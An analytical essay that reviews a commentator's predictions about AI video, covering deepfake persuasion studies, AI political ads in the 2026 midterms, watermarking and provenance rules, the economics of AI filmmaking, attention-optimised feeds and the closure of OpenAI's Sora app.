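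He overstated how little the truth mattered. SBS's *‘Balenciaga Pope’ might not have been real. But its impact is* reported that some people knew immediately that the image was fake, which implies that others did not. Still, experiments support his central point. Clark and Lewandowsky also made a deepfake of the bribery confession. People who saw it without a warning rated the official's guilt at 2.14, compared with 0.62 for people whom the researchers had told it was fake and −0.29 for a control group that could not hear the confession. The warning removed only about 60% of the effect, and the fake influenced even people who believed the warning. The official was fictional, however, so some participants may have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge.

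Studies with real politicians had similar results. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, a deepfake that viewers found hardly credible still gave them a false belief and lowered their opinion of the politician. PsyPost described a study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which deepfakes damaged reputations even when viewers recognised the videos as fake. The American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi appear to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the Capitol.

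Romero also wrote that video "seldom changes minds", but these results are evidence against that claim. A fake can change what people think of someone even when they don't believe it is real, so his line between expression and deception is less clear than he suggests. Jokes like the Pope's coat also depend on an audience that knows what is real, and Documentary magazine argues that generative video is eroding that shared sense of reality.

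### Distribution and the midterms

Romero's second reason not to worry about misinformation is that its bottleneck is distribution through social media, not production by AI. CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024) similarly argued that political disinformation owes more to people's susceptibility to gossip than to deepfakes.

Yet in the same essay he imagined perfect counterfeits of Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping declaring World War III on television, leaving viewers unsure whether to run for their lives. This fits badly with his argument, since a television network is a distribution channel and a forger would have to get past its staff. The closest real case is a fake video from March 2022 in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, appeared to tell his people to surrender. According to The New Atlantis, it was "debunked within minutes". Clark and Lewandowsky call it a "near miss",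 largely because the fake was poor. A better fake might take longer to debunk, but a living president can still go on air and deny it.

The scene works better as a picture of doubt, in which viewers hesitate over a real announcement because it might be fake. *Liar's dividend* reports that something similar happened during the 2026 Iran war, when people wrongly identified a real video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as AI-generated. Read this way, the scene fits Romero's February argument about trust and does not contradict the one about distribution.

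The distribution argument also doesn't apply to fraud that targets one person. In his 2025 essay, Romero imagines a video call in which a father sees his daughter in handcuffs, begging for help. This fraud only has to deceive the father, so the difficulty of reaching the public doesn't protect him.

The 2026 US midterms tested the argument on a large scale. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than $137 million had been spent on them, compared with less than $50,000 detected in 2024. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put the later total at $187 million and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated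 groups.

These sums paid for showing the ads to voters, which supports Romero's view that distribution is the expensive part. They don't measure how many voters an ad fooled or swayed. Many uses were mundane, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage.

An ad for Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. The crayon is obvious caricature, but a viewer could easily take the words for Talarico's own. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that such ads may influence even viewers who recognise them as AI, and may lead others to believe nothing at all.

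### Can marking the fakes restore trust?

A member of the team that built Veo replied in the comments under Romero's December essay that Google tags every image and video from its models with SynthID, an invisible watermark, so that people can verify that AI made them. Google also belongs to C2PA, a consortium whose standard attaches signed metadata about a file's origin. Romero later supplied some evidence for this reply. In 2025 he wrote that he could no longer tell that a Google-generated image of Trump was fake, and knew only because of the watermark.

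In the bribery example, marks that exposed nine in ten of the 90 fakes would raise the probability of guilt from 36% back to 85%. But forgers can choose a model that adds no mark, and those who most want to deceive have the most reason to do so. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary of his essay on Sora, the researcher Ethan Zuckerman expects governments to require watermarks but thinks people can easily bypass them. Metadata is easier to lose than a watermark, because a screen recording of the clip doesn't copy it.

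Governments have begun to require disclosure anyway. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two sets of rules. Since 20 February 2026, India has required online intermediaries to label synthetic media prominently, embed permanent provenance markers and prevent their removal. Since 2 August, the EU's AI Act has required people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose it, with an exception for obvious art and satire. The United States has only a patchwork of state laws on political ads. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the many ads without a disclosure to this patchwork. According to the October count, more than 70% of the AI campaign videos had no disclosure. The warning experiments suggest that a label, where there is one, will weaken a fake's influence but not end it.

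The alternative is to mark genuine footage. Kelly expects trusted cameras to record in the metadata that an image is unaltered. Alex Bores, a New York politician, makes a similar case in an interview reported by Fortune (2025). He calls deepfakes a "solvable problem" and compares the remedy to HTTPS, the system of digital certificates that made people willing to bank online. This would deal with forgers who use unmarked models, because their videos would lack a valid signature. But it works only once most cameras sign what they record. Until then, a missing signature doesn't show that a video is fake, and the bystander with an ordinary phone still has no signature to show that their footage is real.

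## What does AI video change for filmmaking and entertainment?

Filmmakers now use AI to make shots, advertisements and entire productions, but people still do much of the work of writing, choosing and joining the clips. AI video has so far changed entertainment less than Romero feared. OpenAI's AI video feed peaked at about a million daily users in autumn 2025 and closed the following spring. Users made and shared its clips, whereas Romero had warned of platforms that generate videos themselves and tune them to hold attention.

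### The ten-minute video

In February 2024 Romero wrote in The Algorithmic Bridge that it was "not crazy" to imagine that within a few months a model could make complex 5- or 10-minute videos with several scenes and characters. He was extrapolating from the pace of progress. A year earlier, a well-known example of AI video was a crude clip of Will Smith eating spaghetti.

Sora never came close to that length. The first release was limited to 20 seconds, and Sora 2 Pro could produce 25 by the time OpenAI closed the service, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Twenty-five seconds is a twelfth of the lower end of Romero's forecast. His forecast about scenes was more accurate, since even the first Sora could fit several shots into one clip.

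Longer videos take much more computation for this type of model. A standard transformer compares every patch of video with every other patch, so a clip 12 times as long needs 12², or 144, times as many comparisons. OpenAI never disclosed whether Sora used a shortcut, but a five-minute clip would have required a much larger increase in computation than in length.

Editors can avoid the limit by joining short clips, and artists with early access to Sora soon did. At an OpenAI forum event, two of them presented *Protopica*, a short film that OpenAI had chosen for a screening in New York. Alcolea (2026) reported in *Hace siete meses, OpenAI mató su IA de generación de vídeo* that productions made entirely with AI existed by October 2026, and his outlet, Xataka, had covered a complete Chinese series. Long AI videos therefore exist, but the evidence is for assembled productions, not for the single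 model that Romero imagined.

Joining AI-generated clips is hard because each one starts from new noise. To keep a face or a room the same, the filmmaker has to use a detailed description or reference images, or keep generating clips until one matches. Google built Flow, a filmmaking tool on top of Veo 3, partly to keep characters the same across scenes. Gizmodo found that Flow still made mistakes in an action video, where a SWAT team shot at nothing and the camera angle changed jarringly.

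Romero also noticed this difficulty. In the Veo 3 essay of May 2025, Romero remarked that complex videos "usually require a combination of AI tools" and recommended Flow for longer work. Most of his other examples were in genres where a single clip can stand alone:

- **Fake news:** he could still recognise the presenters as AI "by the teeth, for now".
- **Stand-up comedy:** the model supplied jokes that were not in the prompt.
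- **ASMR:** these are videos of soothing sounds, and he called the term YouTube's most searched worldwide.
- **Advertising:** he jokingly asked where he could get a product called Puppramin.

He also included sports, another attempt at the spaghetti and a category called "prompt theory".

### Slot machine or ATM?

The best-documented production from this period is a commercial for Kalshi, a platform for betting on future events, which aired during the 2025 NBA Finals. Its maker, PJ Accetturo, asked Gemini and ChatGPT for ideas, picked the best and shaped them into a script. Gemini then turned the script into a shot list and prompts for Veo 3. He asked for only five prompts at a time because, with more, "the quality starts to slip", according to eWeek's *First Completely AI-Generated Ad Played During NBA Finals*. When a clip disappointed him, he asked Gemini to change the prompt. He then edited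 the clips together and added music.

Accetturo needed 300 to 400 generations for 15 usable clips, or 20 to 27 attempts each. This supports Romero's slot machine comparison, although he made it about Sora and the commercial used Veo 3. It also counts against his claim that Veo 2, the previous version, was as reliable as an ATM. Romero based that claim on finished clips and on Google's ratings of which videos people preferred, and neither shows how many attempts a particular shot takes. He had complained in The Algorithmic Bridge that AI companies excel at "cherry-picking demos". A producer also has a stricter test than "Can it fool me?", because a convincing clip is useless if it shows the wrong action or doesn't match the next shot.

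Whether such odds matter depends on the price of an attempt. A usable clip costs *c*/*p* on average, where *c* is the price of an attempt and *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. If a ChatGPT Plus subscriber in December 2024 had paid 40 cents a clip and had Accetturo's success rate of about 4.3%, each usable clip would have cost about $9.30 on average. The monthly quota of 50 clips would have produced about two usable clips on average, and none in about one month out of nine.

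The same odds that would have made Sora a poor deal for that subscriber are a bargain for an advertiser. The Kalshi commercial cost about $2,000 and took two days, while the spots that ran beside it probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and took months, by Accetturo's estimate in Michigan Public's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025). He added, "Just because this was cheap doesn't mean anyone can do it." The commercial also suited the technology, because what he described as "crazy people doing crazy things" needs less continuity than a story does.

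In *SOLID LIGHT FROM SPACE*, the artist Alessandro Bavari (2026) made a film of 2 minutes 40 seconds from Sora clips he had discarded. He liked the model's errors and wrote that he would miss its "six fingers and three legs". For most productions, though, discarded clips just add to the cost.

### The missing essay on gains

Romero promised a companion essay on what AI video gives people, but it apparently never appeared. The closest substitute is his essay on Veo 2, where the main gain he names is the ability to express the wildest ideas in the most captivating medium people have. He thought this would help "charismatic leaders" more than liars.

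Romero asks whether the gains from new technology will outweigh the losses. He calls the question unanswerable but senses a "tipping point" approaching, after which people will lose more than they gain. He thinks this because customs disappear so fast that adults no longer recognise their own childhood in their children's. He rejects both degrowth and a sweeping slowdown, and asks only that people remember what they had before. He does not mention the benefits that filmmakers usually claim, which are cheaper films and opportunities for people who could never have afforded a camera crew.

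By November 2025 Romero saw even less to gain from AI video. In his essay on banning it, he wrote that AI video made for leisure was "not better than TikTok" and that the motives for making any other kind were almost always worse. The Kalshi commercial is a fair counterexample. The advertiser wanted a cheap, funny advertisement and got one, and that motive is hardly worse than the ones advertisers had before.

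### The TikTok essay

In June 2025 Romero argued that teenagers had already lost both the means and the will to resist AI-generated videos, though he admitted that he had no contact with any teenagers. He called applied psychology the most dangerous weapon of the twentieth century. If companies don't make their products more addictive, he wrote, "it's because they don't know how", and he expected that they would learn how from AI.

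To explain the mechanism, Romero quoted Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, at length in The Algorithmic Bridge. TikTok has a finite library of videos made by people, and it looks for the one it predicts a given viewer will spend the most time on. A platform with a video model can generate new videos and adjust the model's parameters, step by step, to increase predicted viewing time or any other measure, such as clicks on advertisements or how much a viewer's pupils widen. Karpathy thought that improving the prompts alone might already be powerful enough.

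The argument is sound in principle, because the best possible video must hold attention at least as well as the best one in a library, but the platform still has to find it. A viewer's brain is not part of the network, so nobody can calculate how a small change to a video would alter their attention. The platform would have to train a second model to predict *W* from past behaviour. Romero lists this guesswork among TikTok's weaknesses, yet a generative platform would depend on it too. If the platform optimised hard for a flawed prediction, it might produce videos that score well but bore people.

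Romero also assumed that generated videos would be cheap and human ones expensive. For a platform, the reverse can be true, because creators pay for most of what they upload, while a company that generates videos pays for the computation. Generating twelve hours of ten-second clips a day for one person would take 4,320 clips, which would cost $4.32 even at a tenth of a cent each. The platform could spread that cost by showing each clip to many people, but it would then be tailoring the video to a group rather than to one viewer.

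Romero forecasts that AI could push the time teenagers spend on TikTok from two or three hours a day to 12, roughly all the free time of a young person who sleeps and has no job. That is the most time they would have available, and he gives no evidence that people would come close to it and no date by which they might. A reader of his Veo 2 essay expected the opposite, that people who got used to AI videos would grow sceptical and disengage. Trust and safety specialists raised the same possibility after the Sora app appeared, according to Michigan Public (2025).

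### Vibes and the Sora app

Two AI video feeds appeared within months of the essay: Meta's Vibes in September 2025, and OpenAI's Sora app, released with Sora 2 at the end of that month. The Sora app's main novelty was Cameos, which let people put themselves, or a friend who agreed, into a clip. Domus' *Only AI-created videos, nothing real* (2025) expressed regret that OpenAI had built another endless TikTok-style feed instead of a mobile editing studio.

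OpenAI seemed aware of the danger Romero described. O'Brien's *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’* (2025) reported that the company announced the app with a warning about these risks. Michigan Public's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) nevertheless called the app "highly addictive". Its examples included a fascist SpongeBob and Jesus playing Minecraft.

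*OpenAI’s Sora Makes Brain Rot. It Could Be Huge* (Olson, 2025) described the Sora app as essentially an AI version of TikTok. The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had and topped Apple's App Store chart. But Axios reported that downloads had fallen 45% by January 2026, and the number of daily users soon dropped to less than half its peak.

This decline doesn't refute Karpathy's argument, because the app didn't test it. People wrote the prompts and published the clips, so the feed still selected from existing clips, as TikTok's does. The decline does show that being plentiful and strange isn't enough to make AI-generated clips addictive. It also fits Romero's passing prediction that existing platforms such as TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, not a new one, would win this market.

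### Did the app widen creativity?

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, changed his mind about Sora within days. In *The AI Slop Era Arrives*, he told readers to skip his first articles on Vibes and Sora because he had been wrong. Stratechery's *User-Prompted Video* summarises his revised view that Sora's popularity pointed to a large unmet demand for ways to be creative, which would be good for humanity and bad for Meta. Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* argued the reverse, that the app took the craft out of creative work.

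The Kalshi commercial suggests that making AI video can still involve craft. Accetturo didn't film anything, but he wrote, rejected hundreds of clips and edited the rest. Sora app users could skip all of that by typing a sentence and publishing the result. Warzel's criticism therefore applies better to the app than to video models in general.

Thompson was right that many people wanted to try it, and for someone with no equipment or training, even a ten-second joke may be a first attempt at making a film. But he inferred lasting demand from a few days of popularity, and the later figures only weakly support that. People may have enjoyed the novelty of seeing themselves in a clip more than making it.

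### Likenesses, characters and Disney

The freedom that Thompson welcomed soon caused disputes because users often made jokes with other people's faces and characters. OpenAI restricted videos of public figures, including Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers, only after family estates and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Copyrighted characters such as SpongeBob had also filled the feed in its first week.

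In late 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora users' videos and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. It planned to stream a selection of the videos on Disney+ and to use Sora for special effects, marketing and pre-visualisation (making rough versions of scenes before shooting). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI would pay for the licence in stock warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, rather than in cash.

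The agreement might have shown whether a studio could earn money from videos made by its fans. It collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora, before any money changed hands.

### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and the interface for outside developers followed on 24 September. OpenAI had given little sign of the closure beforehand. It had offered developers longer clips on 12 March and added an editor to the app on 19 March, according to TechInformed.

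OpenAI gave up video generation mainly because it wanted the computing power for a new model for coding and business customers, where it faced strong competition from Anthropic. Sora was losing about $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. With fewer than 500,000 daily users, that was more than $2 per user per day. Sora also no longer led its field, with Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on one public leaderboard. The Sora team had proposed a new model that would make videos inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI decided against paying to train it.

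Romero had foreseen this problem in December 2024, when he wrote that OpenAI's great challenge was to serve 300 million people without the model becoming a "cash drain". Six months later, in the TikTok essay, he took cheap generation for granted. He does not appear to have commented on the closure.

### Back to Hollywood

Sora may return as a tool for professionals. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks between OpenAI and a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. The startup's founders are Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks; Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI; and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The startup would adapt Sora and sell software or services based on it, and OpenAI would receive a stake in the company. According to Zhidongxi's report on the talks (2026), the two sides had not decided whether OpenAI would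 hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it independently. They had not announced a deal.

AI video makes more economic sense in filmmaking than in a free app. A studio can pay for hundreds of failed attempts if the successful ones replace an expensive shoot, whereas OpenAI had to cover that cost for people making jokes. Investors also seem interested. In the same month, The Information's *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off* described a "quiet renaissance" in video AI.

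Katzenberg told Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, that if costs come down, "more films will get made, there will be more jobs". Lower costs could plausibly lead to more films, but that wouldn't necessarily mean more jobs, because each film might employ fewer people. If AI removed 80% of the work on a typical film, studios would have to make five times as many films to employ the same number of people, and audiences would have to find time to watch them. Alcolea describes an industry divided between those who supply the money and those who supply the talent. Lower costs would benefit the first group but may reduce the wages of the second.
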